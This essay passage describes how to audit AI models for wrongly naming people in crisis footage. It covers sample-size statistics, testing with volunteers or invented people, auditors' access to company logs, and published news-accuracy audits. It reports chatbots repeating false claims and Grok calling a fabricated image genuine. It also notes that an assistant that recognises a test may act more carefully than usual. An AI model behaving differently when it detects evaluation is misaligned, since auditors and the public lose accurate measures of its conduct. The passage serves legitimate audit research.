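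A model's refusal rate can differ greatly between languages. In *MultiPriv*, QvQ-72B-Preview refused 0.69% of English requests in the financial category and 28.87% of Chinese ones. A company that tested it only in Chinese would have greatly overestimated how often it refuses in English. Audits also need separate figures for different groups of people in the footage, because face recognition produces far more false matches for some groups than for others.

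An auditor could measure time to correction by asking the assistant the same question every hour from the start of an event. For Hill's name, the time would be counted from her public denial. The slowest cases matter as much as the average, because an assistant that usually corrects itself within an hour may still repeat one person's name for months. The auditor should also ask in several languages, since the correction may appear in only one.

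### How many trials are enough?

Suppose an assistant gives no wrong names in 3,000 trials. If its true error rate were 0.1%, it would have about a 5% chance of doing so (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, a million answers would contain about 1,000 wrong names. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below ten in a million, the auditor would need about 300,000 trials without an error.

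When an auditor finds no mistakes, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence. An auditor therefore needs about 300 names with no mistakes to support the claim that at least 99% of the names an assistant gives are right. If the assistant gives a name in only one request out of 20, collecting 300 names takes about 6,000 requests.

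These figures assume that the trials are independent. An auditor who asks about 30 events in 100 ways each also has 3,000 trials, but an assistant misled by a fake news page may give the same wrong name all 100 times. If the assistant gets every question about an event right or every one wrong, the auditor effectively has only 30 trials, and finding no errors rules out only error rates above about 10%. Auditors therefore learn much more from adding events than from rewording questions.

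An auditor comparing two groups needs roughly 2,300 independent trials in each to reliably detect a difference between wrong-name rates of 1% and 2%. An audit covering 14 languages would need more than 32,000 trials. Few organisations could collect that many real events, so most of the trials would have to be simulated.

### Volunteers, invented people and logs

An auditor who tests an assistant on real crisis footage may harm the people in it. Asking Grok on X whether a named man is the attacker creates a public post that links him to the attack, whatever Grok answers. Private tests on real events are safer, but the auditor still has to store accusations against people who never agreed to take part.

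Consenting volunteers could act out the station scene, with one in the green jacket and another on the steps. The auditor would then know who each person was and could test real faces, poor light and awkward angles. The false posts about them should stay on a closed copy of the web, because volunteers couldn't retract a rumour that spread beyond the experiment. Volunteers may be unusually easy or hard to find online. The auditor should recruit people of different ages and backgrounds, and let them withdraw.

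Testing with invented people costs less than testing with volunteers, and nobody has to consent. An auditor could generate thousands of faces, names and employers and vary one detail at a time. The names need checking, because an invented name often belongs to a real person. Web pages made up for the test may also be tidier than real ones, and an assistant that recognises the test may behave more carefully than usual. I would therefore use invented people for the large samples and volunteers to check whether the results hold for real faces.

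An auditor needs the company's logs to see how often users ask about crisis footage, in which languages, and how hard they insist, because neither method can show this. When a name turns out to be false, the company could also search its past answers and count the users who received it. Outsiders can do some of this for Grok's public replies but not for private chats.

Chat logs are sensitive, so the company could remove users' identities and let auditors work on its premises. But an auditor who sees only a sample chosen by the company can't rule out that the company picked flattering examples. The auditor should draw the sample and be free to publish the results. According to Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the head of Microsoft AI recently told the BBC that there is now broad agreement on independent auditors with access to companies' systems.

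### What existing audits have measured

The largest audits so far have tested assistants on the news in general. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages (EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025)). Connor reports that journalists judged 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The questions included "Can Trump run for a third term?" The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of answers and some error in 81%, according to MLex's *AI chatbots significantly wrong on news almost half the time*.

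Poor sourcing accounted for much of this. *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (Tech Brew, 2025) reports significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers, 37% of Copilot's, 36% of ChatGPT's and 30% of Perplexity's. Sourcing failures, including missing sources, affected 72% of Gemini's answers but only 24% of ChatGPT's. An assistant that can't say where a claim came from can't easily tell an independent source from a copy. But the 45% doesn't measure how often assistants name the wrong person. An earlier BBC study came slightly closer because it counted factual mistakes. *7 ways we're trusting AI too much* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that about a fifth of answers in that study contained one, such as a wrong date, number or person.

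NewsGuard's audits roughly measure withholding. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share of prompts that the chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero (beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that companies had made the chatbots answer more prompts and given them access to the web.

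These figures imply that the share of responses that neither declined nor repeated the claim rose from 51% to 65%. But the share of falsehoods among answered prompts also rose, from 26% (18 ÷ 69) to 35%, so answering more often doesn't explain the whole increase in falsehoods. The web searches may have brought in some of the false claims.

Later tests gave mixed results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) found that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Full Fact (August 2026) reported 39 major errors in a five-month trial in which it asked chatbots neutral questions before and after publishing each of its fact checks. One error concerned a fabricated image of people linking hands around a power plant in Iran, which Grok called genuine both before and after the fact check appeared.

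The before-and-after design could nearly be used as it is to measure time to correction. OpenAI and Google objected to parts of the method, including its use of older models, the companies' developer interfaces, and links instead of uploaded files. The choice of interface could matter a great deal for naming, because the developer version may lack the app's instructions or search tool. An auditor should test the product that people use during a crisis and record its version and settings.

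Full Fact has since begun a regular benchmark. Its staff asked five leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers for accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The models were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. They sometimes presented outdated information as current, but none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. Full Fact promises in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* to publish the results in full. Daily repetition would also suit an audit of naming, but Full Fact's questions concern matters such as voter ID and asylum support, not people in videos.

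Researchers at Forum AI found errors in 44% of chatbot answers about breaking news and 26% of answers on longer-lasting topics, according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*. An audit that starts the day after an event would therefore miss the hours when accuracy is hardest. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that carefully chosen evidence improved fact-checking more than a smarter model did. An auditor could run each case twice, once with an ordinary search and once with only the independent sources, to see whether a wrong name came from the material or from the assistant's judgment.

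No published audit seems to test directly whether assistants name private persons in crisis footage while the facts are still unsettled. *MultiPriv* comes closest, because it asks models to re-identify people from pictures and scattered details. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused most consistently, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often. But the test doesn't include a spreading rumour, a police statement that arrives the next morning, or a user who already has a name and wants it confirmed.
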